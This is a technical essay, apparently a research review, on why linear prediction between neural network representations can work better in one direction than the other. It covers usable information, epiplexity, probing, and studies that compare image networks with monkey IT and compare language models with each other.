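The objection can be made precise, however. If we add every predictor f∘t to V, X has at least as much usable information under this larger family as t(X) had under the original one. The gain from computing t therefore disappears once the decoder is allowed to do the same computation as the model.

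Xu and colleagues reply that the data processing inequality suits machine learning less well than communication, where it limits how many bits a channel can transmit. Representation learning aims to find features that make prediction easier, and mutual information cannot measure this improvement because processing the data never increases it.

When comparing two models, it also matters whether a model or the decoder does the computation, because the decoder is part of neither model. If a decoder multiplies x₁ by x₂, its success shows that A has both bits. But if a linear decoder succeeds from A's second layer, A has already done the nonlinear part of the computation, and its later layers can use the result too.

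#### The same dispute in probing

Researchers who train probes on language models have met the same problem. BERT is a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two words in different contexts. Under this assumption, a sentence and its vectors determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with any property of the words, such as their parts of speech. By this measure, even a perfect probe reveals only facts about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

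Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector whatever its context. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines fastText's vector, so fastText's vector cannot contain more Shannon information than BERT's. But when they trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. In English, it was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText. They attribute the cases where BERT did worse to the difficulty of learning the best predictor from limited data.

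In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) defined information so that it depends on the amount of data. Their agent starts with prior beliefs and learns from N examples. The information in X about Y is how much X reduces the agent's average penalty when predicting Y. This measure can be negative, because an agent with few examples may learn a misleading pattern. As a baseline, they gave every word a fixed random vector. These vectors identify a word just as fastText's vectors do, but the agents needed much more data to get almost as much information from them.

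The new measure does not obey the data processing inequality either. In the counterexample, X is a count from a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and Y is a bit that equals 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(X − θ)). The agent knows these formulas but not θ. It can compute the correct probability from X − θ, but if it is given only X, it must average over its beliefs about θ, so its predictions are worse. Subtracting θ therefore makes X more informative about Y to this agent.

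#### Information in the choice of function

In a blog post defending the inequality, Lydia Nottingham argues that information enters through the choice of the function t. The agent in the counterexample doesn't know θ, and a function that subtracts θ supplies it. Someone decrypting a message by brute force must know the language to recognize the plaintext among meaningless candidates. Models such as BERT learned their processing from far more data than the examples in the equations. Nottingham stresses that this is a tentative view from outside the field.

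The argument works well against the counterexample, where the gain comes from the agent not knowing θ and shrinks as the agent learns θ from more examples. If V contained a predictor of the same form for every possible θ, usable information would not rise at all, because the best predictor in V would already use the correct θ.

This objection is weaker against the RSA example. The public key determines the private key, so an observer with unlimited time can compute the private key from it without knowing any language. Giving this observer the private key saves computation but adds no Shannon information.

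A's second layer is in between. Its formula contains no unknown number, but A had to learn it in training. If the first layer had 1,000 bits, there would be 499,500 possible pairs to multiply, and specifying the right one would take about 19 bits. Neither Shannon's measure nor usable information includes these 19 bits, because both are defined for a known joint distribution of X and Y. Nottingham is therefore right that choosing a function can require information. But the 19 bits are needed only once, whereas the layer makes one more bit readable for every input.

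### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues study created information without choosing a target to predict. They ask what an observer with limited computing time can learn from the data as a whole. For a dataset X and a time limit T, they consider every probabilistic model P that runs within the limit and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

Here |P| is the length of the model's program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. For the chosen model, the first term is called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second is called time-bounded entropy and measures what still looks random to the observer. Neither quantity involves a second model, so a layer with high epiplexity could still be a poor linear predictor of another model's activations.

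A deterministic computation can increase either time-bounded entropy, which measures apparent randomness, or epiplexity, which measures learnable structure. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a random string of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from truly random ones. The Shannon entropy of the output is still only k bits. If such generators exist, the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers rises from about k to almost n, while epiplexity stays close to constant.

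If a short program can reverse a computation, the computation increases the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy by at most about the program's length, provided the observer has enough extra time to run the program. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise people who generate synthetic data to avoid transformations with simple, fast inverses.

They also measured time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for rule 30 and two similar programs, rules 15 and 54, by training language models to predict a row of 64 cells from the row 48 steps earlier. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models quickly learned to predict, so both quantities were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, although a transformer had learned to predict it over eight steps. Rule 30's time-bounded entropy was as high as possible, and its epiplexity was almost zero. Rule 54 produces a mixture of randomness and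 structure, and the models kept improving with more training. It had the highest epiplexity of the three.

Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. In the chess experiment, putting the final board before the moves raised both the loss and the epiplexity, which suggests that the harder prediction task made the networks learn more of the game's structure.

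## What a one-way linear prediction can mean

Suppose a linear decoder predicts Y, a layer of model B, almost perfectly from X, a layer of model A, but predicts X badly from Y. A may have all of B's information and more, or B may have the same information in a form that a linear decoder can't read. A may also have a lot of variance unrelated to B, or the gap may come from noise and limited data. We can't distinguish these cases from R² alone, but we often can with a few further tests.

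### Y has discarded information

Suppose n is a whole number picked at random from 0 to 19. X is a one-hot code for n, meaning it has one unit for each number, and the unit for n is 1 while the rest are 0. Y is a one-hot code with four units for the remainder when n is divided by 4.

A linear decoder gets Y from X by adding X's units. For example, Y's unit for remainder 1 is the sum of X's units for 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. R² from X to Y is therefore 1.

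In the other direction, a remainder of 1 leaves five equally likely numbers, and the best guess gives each of their units the value 1/5. This has a mean squared error of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Without Y, the best guess is 1/20 for every unit, with an error of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. So

R²(Y → X) = 1 − 0.8/0.95 = 0.158

A stronger decoder can't predict X from Y with lower squared error, because the linear decoder already outputs the true average of X for each value of Y.

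Layers in real networks discard information too, for instance when ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Almudévar and Ortega note that this kind of asymmetry is unavoidable in their framework, because a layer is a decoder from its input to its output, but if the layer is not invertible, there may be no decoder from the output back to the input.

A collision is a pair of inputs with the same Y but different X, such as the numbers 1 and 5. A single collision proves that Y has lost information about X, so no decoder can recover X exactly from Y.

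Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues use a softer version of this idea, called the information imbalance, in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025). For each input, they find the nearest neighbour in one representation and check how close it is in the other. One of their examples is y = x². Inputs with similar x always have similar y, but 2 and −2 have the same y and are far apart in x. If x is spread symmetrically around zero, a linear decoder can't predict either variable from the other. Discarding information therefore leads to one-way linear prediction only if what remains is linearly decodable from X.

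### Y has the information in a different form

Now n ranges from 0 to 31. X is again a one-hot code, with 32 units, and Y is the five binary digits of n. Each digit is the sum of 16 of X's units, so R² from X to Y is 1. X varies along 31 independent directions with equal variance, and the digits cover five of them. Linear R² from Y to X is therefore 5/31 = 0.161, almost the same as in the remainder example.

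But this time Y identifies n completely. X's unit for 31 is the product of all five digits, and every other unit is a similar product in which some digits are replaced by one minus the digit. As with the two bits and their product, the linear decoder fails only because it can't multiply. The score rises as the decoder gains access to larger products:

| Most digits the decoder can multiply together | R² from Y to X |
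|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.806 |
| 4 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 1 |

Superposition may make linear prediction between real networks more accurate in one direction than the other. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose X has one unit for each of N uncorrelated features with equal variance, and Y compresses them linearly into m units. R² is 1 when predicting Y from X and m/N when predicting X from Y. With 1,000 features and 200 units in Y, R² from Y to X is 0.2.

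If only a few features are active at a time, Y may still determine all of them. Results from compressed sensing guarantee that a nonlinear decoder can recover them if the compression preserves the distances between sparse patterns well enough. With k of N features active, the number of units needed grows roughly as k ln(N/k).

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that compress the same features in different ways. If the compressions are random and independent, the paper's regression formula implies that the R² for predicting network B from network A is about the number of units in A divided by the number of features. A network with 800 units would then predict one with 200 units with an R² of about 0.8, and the reverse R² would be about 0.2, even though both encode the same 1,000 features.

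In simulations, heavily compressed networks with identical features scored near zero on linear measures of similarity. Sparse autoencoders were then trained to reconstruct the features from the compressed activations, with only a few features active at once. When the compression was mild enough for the features to be recoverable, one network's recovered features predicted the other's raw activations with an R² near 1. These autoencoders were trained on the true features, which researchers don't have for real models. Autoencoders trained without the true features recovered only part of the lost similarity.

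A single activation function can affect how well a linear map predicts one network's activations from another's. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained copies of one image network from different random seeds and fitted linear maps between them. The maps worked well on activations taken just before each layer's activation function, but in the middle layers they were only moderately accurate on activations taken just after it.

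So they built a decoder that undoes the source's activation function, applies a linear map, and then applies the activation function again. It did much better than a linear map alone, and a seven-layer network trained on a million examples was not substantially better than this decoder. A decoder can therefore be stronger without being large if it matches how the models compute. Their scores average both directions, so the experiment shows that a linear map has the wrong form, but not that one direction is easier to predict than the other.

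### The models differ in their unshared variance

Let s, u and v be independent, with variances 1, 9 and 0.1. Model A has the units s and u, and model B has s and v. Each model predicts the other's copy of s perfectly but can't predict the other's remaining unit at all. R² is therefore 1/1.1 = 0.909 from A to B and 1/10 = 0.1 from B to A.

The part they share is identical. As with the units 10x and 10z earlier, the gap exists only because u varies much more than v. A stronger decoder doesn't help, since u and v are each independent of everything in the other model.

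Scaling every unit to variance 1 makes both scores 0.5 in this example, but it doesn't always work. Suppose A has the units s + u and s − u instead. Each has variance 10, of which s contributes 1, so B explains 0.1 of each unit before and after scaling.

Whitening solves this by recoding a representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. R² then equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by the number of independent directions in the target. For A and B, this is 1/2 whether A predicts B or B predicts A, whichever units A has.

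The sum is the same in both directions, so two whitened scores can differ only if the models have different numbers of independent directions. In the remainder example, the scores after whitening are 1 and 0.158, because X has 19 independent directions and Y has 3 (3/19 ≈ 0.158). Whitening is a good way to test whether a gap comes from variance, but any gap that remains only reflects the number of directions in each model.

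Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how extreme the effect of variance can be. Let a layer contain k variables with variance 1 and M other units with variance σ² that are uncorrelated with them and with each other. The layer predicts the k variables perfectly, but the R² from the variables to the layer is

k / (k + σ²M)

With 10 variables and 1,000 extra units of variance 0.1, the score is 0.09, and it approaches zero as M grows. The formula is the same whether the extra units contain unrelated information or are nonlinear functions of the same k variables, so a low score doesn't show which is the case.

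Their simulation is an example of the latter. They computed every activation from the same two numbers, using a fixed random expansion followed by a small network. At a width of 1,024, linear decoders recovered the two numbers perfectly from the activations, whether or not the network had been trained. Linear prediction of the activations from the two numbers had an R² of about 0.2 for random weights, 0.78 for a network trained to output the two numbers, and 0.99 for one trained with an added penalty on large weights. The penalty discourages storing the numbers in directions with little variance. Because the two numbers determine every unit, a powerful enough decoder could predict the activations perfectly in all three cases.

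In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained an image network with a penalty that concentrated its variance in fewer directions. The share of the network's activity that they could predict from monkey neurons rose from 12% to 29%, while prediction of the neurons from the network got somewhat worse. This fits the variance explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because retraining may also have changed which features the network represents.

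Whitening gives directions with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise, the same weight as high-variance directions. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) warns that noisy directions can produce spuriously high canonical correlations, and recommends keeping only the top principal components, the directions with the most variance.

After whitening, the score depends heavily on the number of components. When Kutluozen and colleagues predicted an image model's whitened representations from the positions of objects in its input, R² fell from 0.17 with 32 components to 0.01 with all 768. Kornblith and colleagues object more fundamentally that variance is informative. Networks trained from different starting weights have similar large principal components, and a score that ignores variance can't distinguish networks that match only in these from networks that match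 only in the smallest ones.

Another option is to score each dimension of the target separately. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which is about comparing models with brains, recommends reporting which dimensions a prediction recovers, alongside its overall accuracy. For A and B, the report would list s as fully recovered both ways, and u and v as missing. This is more useful than the pair of numbers 0.909 and 0.1.

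### Noise and limited data

Suppose B's only unit is s, with variance 1, and A has ten units that each equal s plus independent noise of variance 1. Averaging the ten units reduces the noise variance to 0.1, so R² from A to B is 1/1.1 = 0.909. In the other direction, R² is 0.5 because s can't predict the noise in A's units, even though s is the only signal in either model.

Researchers can correct for this by showing each input twice. The two measurements of one of A's units correlate at 0.5, which is called the unit's reliability. Dividing the R² of 0.5 from B to A by this reliability gives 1. The score from A to B stays at 0.909, because the correction accounts for noise in the target but not in the source, so the score from B to A is now slightly higher.

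With many repeats, researchers usually split them in half, average each half, and correlate the two averages. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all repeats is 2r/(1 + r).

Most artificial networks give the same activations every time for the same input, so they have no noise of this kind to correct. The number of units, the number of inputs and the fitting method can still create a gap.

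Linear prediction can look strongly one-way because few units were recorded on one side, even when both sides are the same network. If a network has 1,000 independent units of equal variance and only 100 are recorded on one side, the full set predicts those 100 perfectly, but the 100 explain only 10% of the full set's variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a source with r independent directions can't linearly explain more of a target's variance than the target's r largest principal components contain. They tested this on DINOv3, an image model, using cartoon scenes with 12 known position coordinates. In one drawing style, the coordinates linearly explained 0.21 of the variance in the model's activations. The limit for any 12 numbers was 0.61, so the coordinates explained about 35% of what was possible. For the same architecture with random weights, the figure was 5%.

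Linear prediction can appear to work in only one direction because there are too few training inputs. A decoder with more source units has more weights to estimate. If the activations are Gaussian, ordinary least squares with p source units and T training inputs has an expected error on new inputs of about T/(T − p) times that of the best linear decoder. Suppose one model has 500 units, the other has 50, and the best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 in both directions. With 1,000 training inputs, the measured R² is about 0 from the larger model to the smaller and 0.47 from the smaller to the larger.

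**Regularization.** Researchers often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty reduces accuracy more when the source has low variance, because the prediction then needs larger weights. Let A's unit be s and B's be 0.1s, with α = 0.01. The units are exactly proportional, but R² is 0.9999 when predicting B from A and 0.75 when predicting A from B.

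The choice of penalty can change the score. With a fixed penalty, the randomly initialized DINOv3 predicted the position coordinates with an R² of 0.33. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation (testing several values on held-out data), the R² was 0.66.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause of the low score from Y to X | Signature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Y discarded information | Some inputs have the same Y but different X | A stronger decoder brings no gain |
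| Y has it in nonlinear form | Inputs that differ in X also differ in Y | A stronger decoder closes the gap |
| X has more unshared variance | The shared directions match equally well both ways | Whitening removes the gap if both have the same number of directions |
| Noise in X | Repeated measurements of one unit disagree | Noise correction raises the score |
| Few recorded units in Y | The score rises as researchers record more units | Matched dimension, with equally many units on each side |
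| Few inputs or a strong penalty | The score changes with more data or another penalty | A same-kind control pair, with the same data and penalty |

Several causes can operate at once. Noise and limited data are worth checking first because they can also distort the results of the other tests. For example, a stronger decoder usually has more weights to fit, so it may do worse than a linear one on a small dataset even if Y contains all the information in X.

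A same-kind control pair is two systems that should match, such as two training runs of one network. If a linear decoder fails between the two runs, its failure between two different models is weak evidence that the models differ in content.

The control should also reproduce any imbalance in the original comparison. In the example of a network compared with itself, matching the dimension means picking 100 of its 1,000 units at random on each side. On average ten of them coincide, and R² is about 0.1 in both directions. This removes the gap, but the low score might suggest that the networks are different. Only a control with 1,000 units on one side and 100 on the other shows that identical networks would give scores of 1 and 0.1.

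This affects how to interpret the control in *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which found that prediction between two monkeys' brain recordings was symmetric. Both monkeys' recordings are noisy and cover few neurons, but when a monkey is compared with a network, only the monkey's data have these limits. Thobani and colleagues list the effect of recording only some neurons as a question for future work.

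### When a stronger decoder still fails

If a stronger decoder succeeds on new inputs, Y contained the information. A failure is harder to interpret because Y may have discarded the information, the decoder may still be too weak, or it may not have had enough data to learn the right function.

In the binary digits example, if the strongest decoder available can multiply only two digits at a time, R² rises from 0.161 to 0.484 and stays there however much data the researcher collects. The researcher might conclude that Y contains about half of X in nonlinear form and that the rest is lost, even though Y contains all of X. If Y is computed from X by a one-way permutation, no practical decoder could recover X, although Y determines it completely.

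Two inputs with identical activations in Y but different activations in X would prove that Y lacks some of the information in X. Such exact collisions are rare in real networks because different texts almost always produce at least slightly different activations. Researchers can find near-collisions, where two inputs are almost identical in Y and far apart in X. A decoder would have to magnify tiny differences to separate them, so a little noise or rounding would ruin its predictions. Near-collisions are good evidence that the information is unusable in practice, but they don't prove that it is gone.

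Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similarity depends on the decoder family, and that two representations may appear different under a rigid decoder and identical under a more expressive one. If a prediction fails, the safe claim is that decoders of the tested kind, trained on that much data, could not recover X from Y. This may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what B's next layer can use, since that layer is also a limited decoder.

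### Whole layers and single features

So far, X and Y have been whole layers. Often the question is whether a single feature, such as a unit u in model B, has a counterpart in model A. Let a be the vector of A's activations, and let the readout w·a be the weighted sum of A's units that best predicts u.

Both u and w·a are single numbers, so a linear fit between them has the same R² in either direction. One-way linear decodability therefore can't occur between a feature and its own readout.

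The asymmetry appears only when we compare the feature with the whole layer. Suppose layer A has 1,000 independent units of equal variance, and the feature u equals one of them. The layer predicts u perfectly, but u explains only 0.001 of the layer's variance. This score is low because u can't predict the other 999 units, so it is no reason to doubt that A contains u.

Likewise, if A perfectly predicts every unit in a layer of B, each unit exactly matches one of A's readouts, and B fails only in predicting the rest of A.

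It is harder to tell whether w·a is a variable that A has or just a direction that the analyst found. Suppose one unit in A tracks the brightness of an image and another tracks the size of the main object. A linear decoder can read brightness plus size from A, and if B has a unit for this sum, the sum and that unit predict each other perfectly. Yet A may never use the sum. The analyst chose w to fit u, and a layer with many units has a huge range of directions to choose from.

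Testing a linear readout on new inputs does not settle what its accuracy means, because even random networks can have accurate readouts. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, for suitable random units and a sufficiently smooth target, the expected error of the best readout is at most a constant divided by the number of units. In their simulation, readouts from random networks only about 100 units wide predicted the two underlying numbers almost perfectly.

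The same network before training is therefore a useful baseline. For DINOv3, a linear prediction of the 12 position coordinates from the network had an R² of 0.88 after training and 0.66 before, so a good part of this accuracy requires no training. The relative difference was much larger in the reverse direction, where the coordinates explained 0.18 of the trained network's variance and 0.02 of the untrained network's.

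Testing a readout on a different style of input also helps, because a readout that still works is less likely to be an accident of the inputs used to fit it. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West, and tested readouts fitted to one style on the other. The average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. For animal positions, the correlation in the new style was still about 0.76 for the trained network but close to zero or negative for the random one.

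Readouts that need only a few units are also more convincing. *Convergent Learning* (2015) predicted the units of one image network from another with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In some cases, one or a few source units could predict a target unit with no loss of accuracy. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so a match with a single unit depends less on the analyst's choice of weights w than a match with a mixture of hundreds.

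The variance of w·a is a weaker guide to whether a network uses that direction, because a network may rely on a direction with little variance, and one with high variance may have no effect on the output. Among DINOv3 models of increasing size, R² for reading out the positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance that the positions explained fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Whether a network uses a direction is a causal question, which researchers can test by changing the activations along it and observing the output.

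## Studies that measured prediction in both directions

Neuroscientists usually compare an image network with the brain by predicting recorded neurons from the network's activations. A few recent studies have also predicted the activations from the neurons, and others have measured both directions between two artificial networks. These studies usually found that prediction was more accurate in one direction than in the other. It is less clear how much of this gap reflects a difference in content, because the two systems often also differ in noise, variance or number of units.

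### Monkey neurons and image networks

Muzellec and Kar compared image networks with the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognize objects. Forward predictivity is how well the network's units predict the neurons, and reverse predictivity is how well the neurons predict the units. The preprint appeared in 2025 and the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

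York University's press release *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the images as 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and 300 outlines, drawings or artworks of the same objects. An earlier abstract of the work, in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys. The monkeys had to tell two kinds of object apart, with one task for each of the 45 possible pairs. Muzellec and Kar used linear regression to relate these sites to the units of several networks, including AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet50v2 and a Vision Transformer.

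In the forward direction, the better models explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons, but they often had units that could not be predicted from the neurons. Prediction between the two monkeys was symmetric. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks have dimensions that the brain lacks. Kar argues in the press release that a model is not a good hypothesis about the brain if its units can't be predicted from brain activity. Thobani and colleagues also recommend testing both directions, because that is how one would compare two animals.

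Muzellec and Kar call the units that the neurons predict well "common" and the ones they predict badly "unique". The 2025 abstract compares the 10% of units that the neurons predict best with the 10% they predict worst. The best-predicted units were better at predicting which images people and monkeys would find hard to classify. Similarly, neurons that the other monkey's neurons predicted well were better at predicting human behaviour.

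So the ranking picks out units that matter for recognizing objects, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks the information in the unique units. With only ten kinds of object, much of the variance that brains and networks share probably reflects which object is in the picture. Units that track this would be easy to predict from a small sample of neurons and also useful for predicting behaviour. A unit that tracks something subtler could be hard to predict just because few of the recorded neurons respond to it.

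### How much 288 sites could predict

These studies fit a separate regression to predict each network unit from the recorded neurons, and reverse predictivity is the average score over units. The reverse score therefore depends directly on the number of recorded neurons, but not on the number of network units.

A small sample can make prediction much better in one direction than the other even when two systems have the same content, as in the earlier example of a network predicted from 100 of its own units. Suppose that every neuron in a monkey's IT and every unit in a large network layer is a noiseless random mixture of the same 1,000 features. The layer then predicts every neuron perfectly, but 288 neurons explain on average only 29% of a unit's variance.

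Two such monkeys with 144 recorded sites each would explain about 14% of the variance in each other's sites. We would therefore expect the symmetry that Muzellec and Kar found between monkeys whether or not the networks have extra dimensions. But the symmetry does show that their regression method doesn't produce a gap even between two similar sets of recordings.

The example exaggerates the effect of sampling, because real activations have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and a few hundred neurons may capture most of the strong ones. A control with the same imbalance would be a direct test. It would add as much noise as the recordings have to 288 units from a second training run of the network, then measure how well they predict the first network's units. If they predicted as poorly as the monkeys' neurons do, the gap would not be evidence of a mismatch between brains and networks.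 If they predicted much better, Muzellec and Kar's interpretation would be much more convincing.

The reverse score also depends on when the neurons respond. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 networks with recordings from 155 and 109 reliable sites in two macaques. The monkeys saw the same 1,320 images twice, once passively and once while doing a task. Forward predictivity was higher for passive viewing, while reverse predictivity did not differ significantly overall. But in both directions, the task reduced predictivity more for late responses (170–200 milliseconds after the image appeared) than for early ones (70–100 milliseconds). Whether a unit is common or unique may therefore depend partly on the task and the time window, as well as on the brain and the network.

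### Concentrating the network's variance

Kostousov and colleagues raised reverse predictivity from 12% to 29% by adding a training penalty that concentrated a network's variance in fewer directions. They used SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture. They chose it because Muzellec and Kar had found an especially large gap for networks of this kind.

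In many networks, the variance of the i-th principal component falls roughly as

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α means that the first few components account for more of the variance. Kostousov and colleagues estimated α from components 5 to 15 of one layer and added to the training loss a penalty that grew with the distance between α and a chosen target. The architecture and the rest of the training stayed the same.

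They compared the layer with existing recordings from 168 IT sites. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images 50 times each, and the team kept only sites whose responses were consistent across repeats. They fitted ridge regressions in both directions and corrected the scores for noise.

They reached 29% with a strong penalty, in the networks with the largest α (between 1.2 and 1.6). The improvement was spread across the units.

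Concentrating the variance also raises the highest reverse predictivity that 168 neurons could reach, so a score more than twice the ordinary network's doesn't necessarily mean that these networks have more than twice as much in common with the monkeys. The highest possible score is the share of the layer's variance in its 168 largest principal components, according to the limit that Kutluozen and colleagues proved. For illustration, if all units have equal variance and the power law holds for all 3,199 directions that 3,200 images can span, those components have about 17% of the variance when α = 0.4 and about 93% when α = 1.4.

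On these assumptions, 12% would be most of the maximum possible score at the low value of α, and 29% would be less than a third of the maximum at the high value. These limits are rough, because the real spectrum surely departs from the power law somewhere. But they show that α can change the reverse score by far more than the increase Kostousov and colleagues measured.

The same limit applies to Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation. The R² for their random network was only about 0.2, but the network's top two components accounted for just 25% of the variance, so no two numbers could have done much better. In the network trained with a penalty on large weights, the top two components accounted for 99.6%. Reporting this limit next to every reverse score would be useful.

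One result also suggests that the penalty changed other properties of the network besides α. When Kostousov and colleagues applied the penalty but α ended up close to its value in the ordinary network, reverse predictivity was worse than in that network. Forward predictivity also depended more on the penalty's strength than on α.

They describe the loss of forward predictivity as modest, but their combined score suggests that it was substantial. This score, which they take from Muzellec and Kar, is the harmonic mean of the two directions:

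2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

It rose from about 20% to 31%. Given reverse scores of 12% before and 29% after, forward predictivity must have fallen from roughly 60% to roughly 33%. The 60% estimate is uncertain because it is very sensitive to rounding, but the true value is unlikely to be below 50%. Much of the improvement in symmetry therefore came from making the network worse at predicting the brain.

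Kostousov and colleagues also looked separately at common units, which they defined as the 20% with the highest reverse predictivity. For these units, forward predictivity started out higher than reverse predictivity but fell to 37%, while reverse predictivity rose to 45%. The two scores had to cross somewhere, so it has no special significance that they were about equal at intermediate values of α, though Kostousov and colleagues take it as a sign that training had reorganized what the network shares with the brain.

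### Nearest neighbours as a decoder

The studies of language models mostly used the information imbalance, the nearest-neighbour score introduced earlier, which needs no trained decoder. Take N inputs and two representations X and Y. For each input i, find its nearest neighbour in X. Then list all the other inputs by their distance from i in Y, and let rᵢ be the neighbour's position in this list. The information imbalance is

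Δ(X → Y) = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ rᵢ

If X and Y are unrelated, the neighbour is on average halfway down the list, and Δ is about 1. If the nearest neighbour in X is always the nearest in Y too, Δ is 2/(N − 1), which is close to 0. A value of 0.1 means the neighbour is on average 5% of the way down the list. Lower values mean better prediction, unlike with R².

One can think of this as a very simple decoder, which guesses that an input has the same position in Y as its nearest neighbour in X. It can follow curved relationships that a linear decoder misses. Scaling all of X or Y by the same factor doesn't change the result, because only the order of the distances matters. But stretching some directions more than others does, because those directions then have more influence on which inputs are neighbours.

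Acevedo and colleagues tested the score on artificial data. X had ten independent Gaussian units, and Y was a linear function of X with added noise. When the function discarded some of X's directions, Δ was clearly lower from X to Y than from Y to X. Symmetric scores showed that X and Y became less similar, but not which one had lost information.

### Which language model predicts the other?

Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with Llama3-8b, which has 8 billion. They gave both models the same English sentences from novels and represented each sentence by the average of its activations over 20 tokens (words or parts of words) near the end. They compared layers at the same relative depth.

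In the first half of the networks, each model predicted the other about equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama3-8b much better than Llama3-8b predicted DeepSeek-V3. A natural explanation is that the larger model represents finer distinctions between sentences, so that sentences close together in DeepSeek-V3 are also close in Llama3-8b, but not always the other way round. But the models differ in many other ways, including their training data and the number of units per layer. With only one pair of models, we can't tell which difference explains the asymmetry.

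In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues compared five models that are more alike. OPT, Pythia, Llama-3, OLMo and Mistral all have 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer. The team used 20-token passages from three text collections and represented each passage by the activations at its last token.

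They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent features needed to describe how the activations vary locally. The estimates were in the tens, far below the 4,096 units, and peaked in the middle layers. This peak was absent in untrained models and much lower when the words were in random order, so it seems to reflect something the models have learned about language.

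Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks, and their peak layers predicted other models, such as Llama-3, better than those models predicted them. Between Pythia and OPT, the score was low in both directions and nearly symmetric. Every model has the same number of units, so width can't explain the asymmetry. Intrinsic dimension could, because a representation with more independent features can contain one with fewer, but not the other way round. Similarly, if a linear decoder can perfectly predict the target from the source but not the reverse, the source must have more independent directions than the target.

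The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes mainly from two models. A rival explanation is that Pythia was trained on the Pile, one of the three text collections, and a model may draw finer distinctions between texts like those it was trained on.

Llama-3 is newer than Pythia and OPT and generally a better language model, yet they predicted it better than it predicted them. These two studies therefore don't support the conclusion that stronger models predict weaker ones better than the reverse. A much stronger model also predicted Llama-3 better than Llama-3 predicted it, so the asymmetry might be due to something particular to Llama-3. For example, if a few of its units vary far more than the others, they would largely determine which texts count as neighbours, and a neighbour in Llama-3 would be a poor guide to any other model. Repeating the comparison after whitening the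 activations would test this.

### English and its translations

Acevedo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3 English sentences and their translations into other European languages. Prediction was best in the middle layers, where it was about equally good in both directions. In the last quarter of the network, the English activations predicted the translation's activations better than the reverse. The very first layers showed a small gap in the opposite direction, possibly because of how the model splits different languages into tokens.

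This comparison has better controls than the one between two models. Both sets of activations come from the same layer of the same network, so they share a training run and have the same number of units. When the researchers shuffled the sentence pairs, Δ was close to 1 at every layer, as it should be for unrelated texts.

The gap must therefore come from the sentences or from how the network treats the two languages. English dominates the training data of most language models, so the network may represent English sentences in more detail. But a translator may also drop a nuance or resolve an ambiguity, which could make one version more predictive however the network treats the two languages. Translating the same sentences in both directions would help separate the two explanations.

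### Early and late layers

We can check these scores by comparing two layers of one network. All the activations at an early layer determine every later layer, but a later layer doesn't always determine an earlier one. An unlimited predictor would therefore predict the later layer from the earlier one at least as well as the earlier from the later.

Acevedo and colleagues found the opposite in both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b, where late layers predicted early ones much better than the reverse. They suggest that a late layer needs both the meaning that the middle layers have worked out and concrete information about words, so that it can choose the next one. An early layer has the words in a readable form but not yet the meaning. On this view, the result is an example of computation making information usable, because the network can work out the meaning of a sentence from its words and a nearest-neighbour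 decoder can't.

Averaging is a simpler explanation for at least part of this asymmetry. The argument about unlimited predictors requires the activations at every token, but Acevedo and colleagues averaged them across tokens. If a model's initial word vectors don't encode position, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" start with the same average. Later layers take word order into account, so the two sentences' averages differ there. No predictor, however powerful, could recover that difference from the early average.

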